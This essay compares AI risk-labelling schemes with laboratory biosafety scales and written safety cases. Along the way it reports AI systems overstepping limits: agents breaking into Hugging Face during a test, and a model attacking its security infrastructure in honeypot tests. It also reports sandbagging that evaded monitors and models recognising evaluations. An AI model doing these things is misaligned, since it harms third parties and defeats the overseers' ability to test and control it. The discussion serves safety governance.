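The same episode shows a weakness of OpenAI's scheme. Engineers knew from the Critical rating that they needed much better protection, but they had to work out the details under pressure. The duties that come with a High rating are loose as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

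By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On that test, Astra did far better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

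Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user of the operating system full control. This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, though generalizing from these systems to "many" critical ones still took some judgement.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A Critical rating therefore obliges the company to show that its safeguards are good enough, but does not ban the model. Under the current framework, the company itself decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

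In November, OpenAI rated two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra, but not Sol, was also High in AI self-improvement.

### Warning people outside the company

People who will never use Astra may still need to know what it can do. A hospital's security team, for example, needs to know that an AI model can now find unknown flaws in well-defended software, because another developer may soon have a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards. Knowing how well OpenAI guards its own servers is of little use to the team. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters in August that there was an urgency to "prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". A hazard label can give this warning before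 any attack, and it remains relevant if the weights leak.

The label has to name the category for the warning to be useful. A hospital that sees "Critical in cybersecurity" knows to fix its software faster, whereas "Critical" alone could equally be a reason to stockpile vaccines. The developer also has to publish the rating. DeepMind's framework is more reserved than OpenAI's August announcement. It says DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A company could follow that policy without telling the public about a dangerous model that it considered well protected.

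### Ability and inclination

A capability rating also does not measure how a model tends to behave. In 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical. After the break-in, it built "honeypot" tests, in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High in cybersecurity, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when run without its production safeguards, while Astra, which has the higher rating, never tried.

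The more capable model behaved better, at least in these tests, so someone who read the ratings as a ranking of which model was more likely to go wrong by itself could get the order backwards. The result may make GPT-6 Astra look better than it is, though. Mowshowitz describes Astra as already highly aware of being evaluated, and a model that recognizes a test can behave well just during it.

DeepMind counts a model's tendencies when it assesses residual risk but leaves them out of the capability level. That seems sensible, because further training can change a model's tendencies, and a thief who has the weights can retrain the model. But it means a capability label covers only part of the hazard. A model that is both able and inclined to break out of its test environment is more dangerous than one that is only able, even before anyone considers safeguards.

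### When tests cannot settle the question

The main objection to hazard labels is that nobody may be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic said in February 2026 that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective. DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

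Some of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose Heron attempts a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. If its real success rate were 14%, it would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 20 attempts (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The test therefore can't confidently exclude a 14% success rate, which would be plenty for an attacker who can keep trying. To exclude a 1% rate with the same confidence, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, they would have to assume that the task resembled a real attack, that Heron had the right tools and that it performed as well as it could.

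A low test score is weaker evidence of low ability for GPT-6 Astra than it was for earlier models, because OpenAI found that the model could deliberately do badly on a test, or "sandbag", without its monitors noticing. Testers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding doesn't show that it sandbags unprompted.

Showing that a model has an ability is usually easier than showing that it lacks one. Testers could let Astra build working attacks on a browser using computers they controlled, and those attacks were strong evidence of its ability. Testers can't safely ask a novice to make a real biological weapon with a model's help, so they rely on written questions and harmless stand-in tasks, which leave more room for disagreement. Mowshowitz, for example, doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident that they don't".

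Safeguard labels avoid only part of this difficulty. Anthropic could put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without settling the question, but it still needed a rough idea of what the model could do.

Supporters of hazard labels can reply that a company can assign a rating provisionally, without waiting for proof. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its test for a High rating. It treated the launch as High anyway and turned on the matching safeguards. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It took the same approach with Astra, tightening its controls on August 7, more than three weeks before it settled on the rating.

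In practice, a provisional hazard rating works much like a safeguard label, since both let a company install protection before it is sure the model needs it. The hazard rating has the advantage of naming the danger. A government can tell which experts to call from "Possibly High in biology", but would need someone to explain "ASL-3" first.

That advantage is lost if the word "provisional" is dropped. "High" can mean that testers demonstrated an ability or that they failed to rule it out, and an outsider who sees only "High" cannot tell which. Companies also have little reason to remove a cautious rating, since doing so would require the evidence they lacked when they assigned it. If more and more models are rated High by default, the rating will no longer distinguish dangerous models from those that are merely hard to test.

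In a better version, the grade would always appear with its status, such as "High, not ruled out" or "Critical, demonstrated". DeepMind allows for this kind of doubt in one of its definitions. A model reaches the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that the model, without further safeguards, could significantly undermine human control. Testers can apply this label honestly even when their tests are inconclusive, because it doesn't imply that the model could actually do so.

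## The case for two separate scales, as in laboratory biosafety

Biologists use two safety scales for work with germs. They label the hazard of each germ with a risk group from 1 to 4, and the safeguards of each laboratory with a biosafety level (BSL) from 1 to 4. A similar scheme for AI would publish one grade for what a model could do and another for the protection around it, so that outsiders could compare them. Biologists have long used the two scales, but in 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) dropped biosafety levels from its laboratory manual because it had concluded that people were confusing the two.

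### Grading the germ and grading the laboratory

The scales grew out of laboratory accidents. UNC's *Biological Safety Manual* cites four studies that by 1978 had counted 4,079 infections caught in laboratories, and 168 deaths. US laboratories had used the booklet *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* since 1969. The four biosafety levels followed in the 1970s, according to *Biosafety Needs to Redefine Itself as a Science* in Issues in Science and Technology.

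In 1984 two US agencies, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), published *Biosafety in microbiological and biomedical laboratories*, an advisory manual that described each level as a combination of working practices, safety equipment and building features. They took its basic format from the 1969 booklet and from the idea of sorting both germs and laboratory activities into four classes, so the two scales had the same number of grades from the start. WHO's manual, which first appeared in 1983, also used both scales.

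| Grade | Risk group: the germ | Biosafety level: what it adds to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not associated with disease in healthy adults | Basic good practice, usually on an open bench |
| 2 | Causes disease that is rarely serious; prevention or treatment is often available | Training with dangerous germs, limited access, and ventilated safety cabinets for work that could splash or create a fine mist |
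| 3 | Causes serious or lethal disease; prevention or treatment may be available | Separation from other laboratories, double-door entry, filtered air, and low air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out |
| 4 | Likely to cause serious or lethal disease; prevention or treatment is not usually available | A separate building or isolated zone, a change of clothes on entry, a shower on exit, and sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

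The table uses NIH's risk groups, as reproduced in the *Risk Group Database* of ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals. The BSL-3 features come from *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, and the BSL-4 features come from a chart by North Dakota State University.

In the sixth edition of the US manual, which ABSA International quotes, CDC and NIH warn against assuming that a germ in risk group 3 belongs in a BSL-3 laboratory. They treat the risk group as one factor among several, alongside how the germ spreads, what the staff will do with it and how experienced they are.

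The two scales overlap a little. The risk groups take account of vaccines and treatments, which are safeguards, so a new vaccine could move a germ to a lower group even if the germ hasn't changed. The definitions of the biosafety levels also describe the germs that each level suits. Still, each scale can be used without the other, since an inspector can grade an empty laboratory and a virologist can grade a virus that no nearby laboratory holds.

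### One virus at several levels

A laboratory that tests a swab for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, handles a small sample and can often inactivate it first. A laboratory that grows the virus produces much more live virus, so its staff have more chances to catch it. CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens Associated with Coronavirus* therefore recommended different biosafety levels for the two kinds of work. In December 2024, CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* replaced those levels with a single minimum for both.

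| Work with SARS-CoV-2 | CDC's earlier guidance | CDC's guidance since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic testing | BSL-2 | At least BSL-2 |
| Concentrating virus from sewage | BSL-2 laboratory with BSL-3 precautions | At least BSL-2 |
| Growing the virus | BSL-3 | At least BSL-2 |
| Infecting laboratory animals | Animal BSL-3 | At least animal BSL-2 |

CDC tells laboratories to assess each activity, and they can go above the minimum biosafety level. Mount Sinai's *ISMMS SARS-CoV-2 updated policy* (2025) assigns BSL-2 to patients' specimens, "BSL-2+" to laboratory cultures and animal BSL-3 to infected animals. UCLA made the same choices for specimens and cultures but chose animal BSL-2, with extra respiratory protection, for infected animals. The two institutions thus chose different levels for the same kind of work with the same virus, in the same risk group. "BSL-2+" means BSL-2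 with some stricter practices. It is not one of the four levels in the US manual, and its use suggests that for some work BSL-2 seems too weak and BSL-3 excessive.

The European Union's rules for SARS-CoV-2 show what a second scale can reveal. In June 2020, *Commission Directive (EU) 2020/739* (2020) put the virus in risk group 3, but a footnote set containment level 2 as the minimum for diagnostic work that did not involve growing it. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) explained that the footnote was meant to maintain testing capacity. That was sensible, but it meant the containment level reflected the need for tests as well as the danger of the work. Because the directive included both numbers, anyone could see that a group 3 virus was going into level 2 laboratories and ask why. Someone who saw only "level 2" could have thought the virus was milder than the Commission judged it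 to be.

### One germ in several groups

Countries also put the same germ in different risk groups. The bacterium that causes anthrax is in group 2 on NIH's list, but ABSA International shows it in group 3 in the EU, the UK, Canada and Singapore. *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* (Tian and Zheng, 2014) found larger gaps between official lists. Western equine encephalitis virus, which can inflame the brain, was in group 2 for NIH, group 3 for the EU and the most dangerous group in China. China also numbers its groups in reverse, with group 1 as the most dangerous, so a foreign reader who saw only the number could mistake the most dangerous germs for the least dangerous.

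Some of this disagreement is reasonable. A germ that escapes in a region where it already circulates adds less danger than it would somewhere new, because more people may be immune. Grades also differ because lists serve different purposes. Anthrax is in NIH's group 2 for laboratory safety, but Tian and Zheng found it in the top category of CDC's list of potential bioterrorism agents. A hazard grade therefore depends on whether it covers accidents or attacks, and an AI grade would have to specify which.

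More worryingly, US officials have changed hazard grades to fit safeguard grades. In 2020 CDC recommended BSL-3 for the new coronavirus, and NIH then advised treating it as a group 3 germ "to align with CDC's assessment", according to NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2*. When CDC lowered the level in 2024, NIH lowered the group to match, according to Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). UMBC's *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024) records that NIH also moved West Nile virus and St. Louis encephalitis virus to group 2 "for consistency with containment guidance".

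These changes may all have been right. CDC had reviewed the coronavirus's characteristics and its effect on the population, and the same evidence could justify a lower grade on both scales. But if one agency regularly copies another's grade, matching grades are no longer independent evidence that the protection suits the danger.

### What the WHO changed in 2020

In the foreword to the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, the WHO called the paired scales a logical starting point but said they had led to a "misconception" that a germ's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. The actual risk, the WHO wrote, also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff.

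Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues, all seven of whom contributed to the new edition, explained the reasoning in *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards* while the revision was under way. They wrote that the shared numbering had led people to assume that group 2 germs must go in BSL-2 laboratories, group 3 in BSL-3 and group 4 in BSL-4. Many laboratories then skipped the assessment of their own work because the number seemed to make it unnecessary. Laboratories typically handled Ebola virus only in high-containment facilities, whatever the procedure. Kojima and colleagues suspected that this had contributed to the spread of expensive buildings, which poorer countries often could not afford to run without outside support.

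The misreading is easy to find in print, though WHO gave no survey of how common it was. For example, *Pathogen Security*, a paper on securing dangerous germs, states that "Risk Group 3 requires biosafety level 3 containment and practices" and cites WHO's manual for the scheme.

The evidence that the misreading did harm is weaker. Kojima and colleagues cite a review that found that human factors, such as misused protective equipment and poor training, caused most recent laboratory infections, and engineering failures caused few. This is a good reason to train staff, but it doesn't show that the engineering was unnecessary. If filters and airlocks were working well, most of the remaining infections would still come from human error.

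The new manual has three sets of measures with names in place of numbers:

- **Core requirements** are the minimum for all work with germs. They cover, among other things, good technique, training, a suitable room, protective equipment, waste treatment and emergency plans.
- **Heightened control measures** are additions for work whose risk is still too high, such as safety cabinets or extra protective equipment. Staff choose the ones that address the risks they found.
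- **Maximum containment measures** are detailed, strict requirements for very high-risk work, especially where an escape could be catastrophic.

To choose safety measures, a laboratory gathers information about the germ and the planned work, then judges how likely an exposure or release is and how bad it would be. If the risk is too high, the laboratory picks a strategy, installs the measures and reviews them later. Kojima and colleagues wanted protections to vary more continuously than the old levels did, so that a laboratory could add one safety cabinet for one procedure without adopting everything in a higher level.

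ABSA International notes that WHO's manual still lists risk groups, which grade germs by hazard, as one basis on which a country can regulate them. The US kept its four biosafety levels, as CDC's 2024 coronavirus guidance shows.

Some researchers welcomed the change. *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections* examines past infections with two kinds of bacteria that researchers usually had to grow at BSL-3. It concludes that researchers could handle early cultures with small amounts of dilute material in a safety cabinet in a BSL-2 laboratory. Under the new approach, a laboratory can make that argument about a single procedure without first getting the bacteria regraded.

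Cena-Diez (2026), in *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*, agrees that automatically pairing a germ's risk group with a biosafety level protects some work too much and other work too little. But the alternative is hard to apply, because existing guidelines leave each institution to turn the principles into a decision. Cena-Diez's framework combines the germ's risk group, the exposure a procedure creates and other factors, such as staff experience, into a biosafety level. In six worked examples, the results agreed with WHO and US recommendations. However, Cena-Diez chose the examples and has yet to test whether different assessors would reach the same level for the same work.

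Biosafety professionals also have gaps in their knowledge of which measures work, according to *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a project involving WHO. A case-by-case assessment depends directly on that knowledge, while a fixed level spares each laboratory from filling the gaps alone.

### Nine combinations

A small invented scheme can illustrate the benefit of a second scale. Suppose each AI model has a hazard grade of A, B or C, with C the most dangerous, and an installed protection level of 1, 2 or 3, with 3 the strongest. The mapping rule requires level 1 for A, level 2 for B and level 3 for C.

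| Hazard | Level 1 installed | Level 2 installed | Level 3 installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Match | Over-protected | Over-protected |
| B | Under-protected | Match | Over-protected |
| C | Under-protected | Under-protected | Match |

Of the nine combinations, three match, three are under-protected and three are over-protected. Someone who knows only that a model is hazard B, or only that it has level 2 protection, cannot tell which of these applies. The grades at the ends of the scales are a little more informative, since a hazard A model cannot be under-protected and a model with level 3 protection always satisfies the rule. But a hazard C model's protection could still be sufficient, one level short or two levels short.

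Suppose a regulator oversees 90 models, ten for each combination of hazard grade and protection level, and 30 of them are under-protected. With only the hazard grades, the regulator could ignore the A models but would have to inspect all 60 of the B and C models to find those 30. With only the protection levels, it could ignore the level 3 models but would still have to inspect the other 60. With both labels, it could inspect only the 30 under-protected models.

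Using two scales works only if the second label describes installed protection. If a developer publishes the hazard grade and the required level, the label for a hazard C model will always be "C, requires 3", whether or not the protection is in place. The second half of that label adds nothing for anyone who knows the rule that maps grades to levels. Biologists use "BSL-3" both for what a procedure needs and for what a building has, but a laboratory manager can usually tell which one a colleague means.

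### When the required level hides the hazard

A required level can carry less information than the hazard grade behind it. Suppose the company decides that hazard B needs level 3 protection, as C already does. Anyone who knows the rule can still work out the required level from the hazard grade, but they can no longer work out the grade from the level, because level 3 could mean B or C. A government that wanted to know whether a model had moved from B to C could not tell from the required level alone.

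The new rule also changes the verdicts in the table, although no model or safeguard has changed. A hazard B model with level 2 protection, which matched under the old rule, is now under-protected. Of the nine combinations, three now match, four are under-protected and two are over-protected. Anyone who publishes a gap therefore needs to state which version of the rule they used.

A required level can also reflect more than the hazard. CDC's old BSL-3 recommendation for growing the coronavirus was based on the activity as well as the virus, but a reader who sees only "BSL-3" can't tell how much each contributed.

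### AI schemes with both scales

Several AI companies already have the parts of a two-scale scheme. Anthropic separated capability thresholds from safeguard levels in 2024, G42 lists thresholds beside its levels of mitigation, and Google DeepMind recommends one of RAND's security levels for each of its Critical Capability Levels. DeepMind recommends the same security level, 2+, for dangerous abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, so readers cannot tell from the level alone which danger is involved.

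These schemes mostly pair a hazard with a required level and leave out the installed protection. In May 2025, however, Anthropic said it had installed protection for Claude Opus 4. In the invented scheme, that is like installing level 3 while unsure of the hazard. Every cell in the level 3 column satisfies the rule, so a developer who can't determine the hazard can install level 3 and accept that it may be more than the model needs. The table would not have worked for OpenAI's Astra in August 2026, because the mapping rule for Critical models was still unfinished.

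Laboratory experience suggests that the mapping rule should also account for how a model is used, because the exposure it creates depends on how it is released, much as the exposure from a virus depends on the laboratory procedure. The same hazard grade could then lead to different requirements for internal testing, public access and release of the weights. The comparison is limited because a laboratory chooses its own procedures, while an AI developer can't know in advance what millions of users will try.

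Two scales would also allow a public body to define the hazard grades, perhaps on a scale like the one proposed in the United States in November 2026, while developers reported their safeguards. This division would make it harder to adjust one scale to suit the other, provided that neither party copied the other's answer, as NIH copied CDC's.

### Tying capability to access

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a three-tier mapping rule for one safeguard, control over who can use a system. They argue that how capable a system may become and who may obtain it are separate decisions, which debates about open and closed models tend to conflate.

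| Tier | Capability | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Deliberately limited | Broad; anonymous use is acceptable | Can be open |
| 2. AI for Exploration | Substantial, but below the frontier | Registration, identity checks and terms that tighten with capability | Open or restricted |
| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | At or near the frontier | Only vetted organizations and purposes, with full records | Not publicly downloadable |

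An assessor scores the system from 1 to 3 on each of four axes: capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field where people use it, and its declared use and safety record. The system's tier is its highest score. For example, a coding agent might score 2 on capability, 3 on autonomy because it runs for long periods with little supervision, 1 on the stakes of its field, and 2 on its declared use and safety record. Its autonomy score would put it in Tier 3.

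Toh and Jain describe two limits. The "Capability Boundary" is a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system. Below it, the "Accessibility Boundary" limits how widely people may use a system. They write this second limit as X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where X is the level of access, from 0 (none) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). B, the most access permitted, must not rise as capability (C), autonomy (A) or the stakes of the field (D) increase, and must not fall as evidence of safety (S) improves. It reaches zero at the ceiling. The formula shows which way each factor can move B, but it doesn't determine how much access any actual model should have. The curves in the paper are illustrations.

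The proposal has a clear advantage over a bare capability rating, because a user or regulator can see what follows from the grade. Toh and Jain also want independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers, so that a developer could not quietly change the definitions. They have a good reason to keep the most capable weights off the open internet, citing an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's open model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200.

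But the tier number combines capability and access in one label again, much as "ASL-3" did in 2023. Taking the highest score also discards a lot of information. Four axes with three possible scores each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, of which one leads to Tier 1 (every score is 1), 15 lead to Tier 2, and 65 lead to Tier 3. Many of the 65 may never occur, since capable systems also tend to be more autonomous, but "Tier 3" could still describe either a highly capable model or a modest one that controls part of a power grid.

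Toh and Jain would provisionally move a system up a tier if its developer has not shown that its safeguards work. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means a high tier can reflect weak evidence about protection as well as strong evidence of danger. Publishing the four scores beside the tier would remove most of this ambiguity and take little work.

The access rules also cover only part of the protection. A Tier 3 developer could vet every customer and still have its weights stolen. Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights leak and that some developers will publish them regardless. They expect their scheme to make this rarer but not to end it.

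### When readers merge the scales

If trained biologists confuse two scales, journalists and politicians may do no better with AI. Something like this happened in 2020, when the EU put the coronavirus in risk group 3. ASIS International's *EU Classifies COVID-19 as Mid-Level Threat to Workers as Countries Reopen* relayed a Reuters report that this grade let employers take less stringent measures than a higher one would have. EUROGIP's *Prevention and SRAS-Cov-2* (2020) reports that critics in the European Parliament wanted a higher hazard grade, group 4, to secure the strongest protection for workers, and that the Commission replied that workers would get the same protection in either group.

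This is a serious problem, but a single scale doesn't avoid it. People who see only "group 3" or only "High" can also guess wrong about the protection, and they have no second label to check against. The particular danger of two scales is that officials may start to treat a mismatch as an error and adjust one grade to fit the other, which would hide the differences the second scale is meant to reveal.

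Using different symbols for the two scales might reduce confusion. Kojima and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to the shared numerals, and a label such as "hazard C, protection 2" at least gives readers no matching numbers to equate. Anthropic used matching numbers, as the biologists had, when it named a threshold "CBRN-3" and attached it to ASL-3. Words may also work, as WHO evidently hoped when it replaced its levels with "core", "heightened" and "maximum". But WHO also changed its method, so even if the confusion fades, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

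The most useful label would give a system's hazard grade, the protection level it requires and the level it has, as in "hazard C, requires 3, has 2". Developers have reason not to publish the installed level, because it could embarrass them and help a thief choose a target. They could give it to a regulator in confidence, but the public would then have only the hazard grade and the developer's promise to provide the required protection.

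## The case for a written safety argument instead of levels

Someone who reads the label "hazard C, requires 3, has 3" still has to trust that level 3 is enough for hazard C. People who favor written safety arguments want the developer to explain why it is enough for a particular system in a particular setting, in a document called a safety case. Anthropic moved towards this approach in February 2026, when it stopped defining AI Safety Levels for future models. The WHO had similarly dropped biosafety levels in favor of assessing each laboratory's work.

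### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about what is safe and under which conditions. The developer supports it with evidence, such as test results and inspection records, and with an argument that explains why the evidence makes the claim likely to be true. For the invented model Heron, a very short safety case might be:

- Claim: offering Heron through our online service for the next six months will not make a biological attack significantly more likely.
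- Argument: a novice can get Heron's help only by asking the service or by running a stolen copy. Our filters stop nearly everyone who asks, and thieves are unlikely to get the weights.
- Evidence: 40 expert testers spent 500 hours trying to get weapon instructions past the filters, and all of them failed. A security firm spent a month trying to steal the weights and also failed.

A written safety argument gives critics much more to examine than a label such as "Level 3". They can challenge the evidence, perhaps because real attackers would be more patient than the testers. They can also challenge the reasoning if it omits a route of attack, such as staff accounts that bypass the filters, because the claim could then be false even if every test result was accurate.

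Writing the argument down can also show which protection needs the most work. In the earlier example, attackers using Heron would succeed 0.02 times a year without safeguards, and 0.0002 times with identity checks and filters. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that someone steals the weights, which would return the rate to 0.02. Theft then adds 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 attacks a year, for a total of about 0.0006. Halving the number of attempts that get past the filters would reduce the total to 0.0005, while halving the chance of theft would reduce it to 0.0004. If both improvements cost the same, the company would therefore do better to spend its next dollar on security.

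### Anthropic's February 2026 policy

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic kept capability thresholds but stopped matching them to numbered levels. A table lists the thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each one, and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
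|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | A similar argument that also covers well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
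| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the systems' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the systems will not do this |
| Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Research stronger security, log all critical development work, test alignment and publish findings for outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the AI systems themselves |

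Anthropic said it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. For future capabilities, it called a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and preferred to describe what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover. In an appendix, it kept "ASL" as a name for the protections on its existing models, so its first report under the new policy, from February 2026, still had a section on ASL-2 and ASL-3.

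The company had already begun to doubt its levels in March 2025, when it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. It did so because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model can be close to automating AI research and still offer a weapons expert nothing new.

This is a good reason not to invent an "ASL-5" today. But Anthropic did not replace its lists of controls with a general promise to make strong arguments. The table lists strong arguments as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. In an appendix, it commits to requiring such an argument if it has a clear lead over its competitors. It expects to meet the recommendations on basic weapons and sabotage, but offers no guarantee about the level of safety for automated research.

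In one respect, Anthropic now promises less written argument than before. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the previous policy required an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has no such requirement.

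Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out how the company's models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about what they can do, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and record notable cases in which the company departed from the safeguards it had described.

### What readers learn from the August 2026 Risk Report

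Anthropic tried the format in its *2025 pilot risk report*, which METR and an internal stress-testing team reviewed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the dangers of misalignment (a model having aims its developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to the online guide *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, only the misalignment section sets out its argument formally.

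That section has eight main claims. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". This means, roughly, that the models are very unlikely to have harmful aims that Anthropic has not noticed and that affect their behavior in general. Anthropic supports the claim with four lines of evidence.

| Line of evidence | How unlikely it makes hidden, pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
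| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed adversarially | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific processes used to train these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

None of the four lines of evidence is enough by itself to make the danger "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on their combined strength. As an invented example, suppose someone starts with a 20% suspicion of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each line of evidence halves the odds. Four independent lines would bring the odds to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. If the lines overlapped so much that they were worth only two independent ones, the odds would be 1 to 16, or about 6%. A critic should therefore ask how much the lines overlap. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than it believes,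 which would weaken the evidence from alignment tests.

Claim 6 concerns what would happen if Claim 3 were wrong. Anthropic considers it "likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in particular contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were hidden and pervasive. A reader can learn from this that, for the hidden kind, Anthropic is relying mainly on the models not being misaligned, with monitoring and other controls as a weaker second defence. The label "ASL-3" doesn't include this information, because it describes defences against people who want to steal or misuse a model.

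The report also revealed a gap in the ASL-3 protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on those chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with them, until April 2026. Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections that same May, and outsiders could not tell from the label that the gap existed. A missing route like this can undermine a safety case. But the gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, so requiring a written argument does not guarantee that the developer will find every hole in that argument.

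### Hard to compare and slow to read

Two companies can each argue that their model is safe while assuming different attackers, running different tests and accepting different amounts of risk. Anthropic concedes in its policy that companies may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. Shared levels reduce this problem because RAND's SL3 refers to the same kinds of attacker whichever company uses it. To address it, Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make safety arguments and which arguments are good enough.

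For now, Anthropic mostly judges its own safety arguments, which Williams and Freund describe as the company "grading its own homework". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it needs an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that public readers could not properly assess the conclusions.

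METR has reviewed parts of the reports anyway, and its reviews show how closely outsiders can examine a written argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the February report and draws on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

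That threshold was a doubling in the pace of AI progress, due in substantial part to AI. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than 2" was accurate, but most readers would not have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR could find this out only because Anthropic gave it access to the private figures. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of a separate review of the misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions.

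Length is also a problem. The August report has 186 pages, too many for a hospital manager or a legislator who wants to know how worried to be. Few people will read the reports as closely as Mowshowitz, who was skeptical of them at first but praises them in *Anthropic Risk Report* for revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

Most people will see a summary of a safety case, and summaries tend to reduce the argument to a label. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in August, up from "very low" in February, and The Next Web notes that most coverage led with that rating, which is itself a label. A safety case can explain a label to people who have time to check the argument, but it is unlikely to replace the label for everyone else.

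### Losing levels and losing commitments

Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and many people treat this as part of the same change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the company as replacing a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses. Anthropic had encouraged this reading by writing in its original commitment that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safeguards cannot keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

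A company can choose between levels and a written safety argument separately from deciding how binding its commitments are. It could keep numbered levels but allow itself to ignore them whenever a rival pulled ahead, or it could abolish levels and promise not to release any model until an outside reviewer had accepted its safety case. The US Department of Energy requires a documented safety analysis for its more hazardous nuclear facilities, so a written argument can be compulsory.

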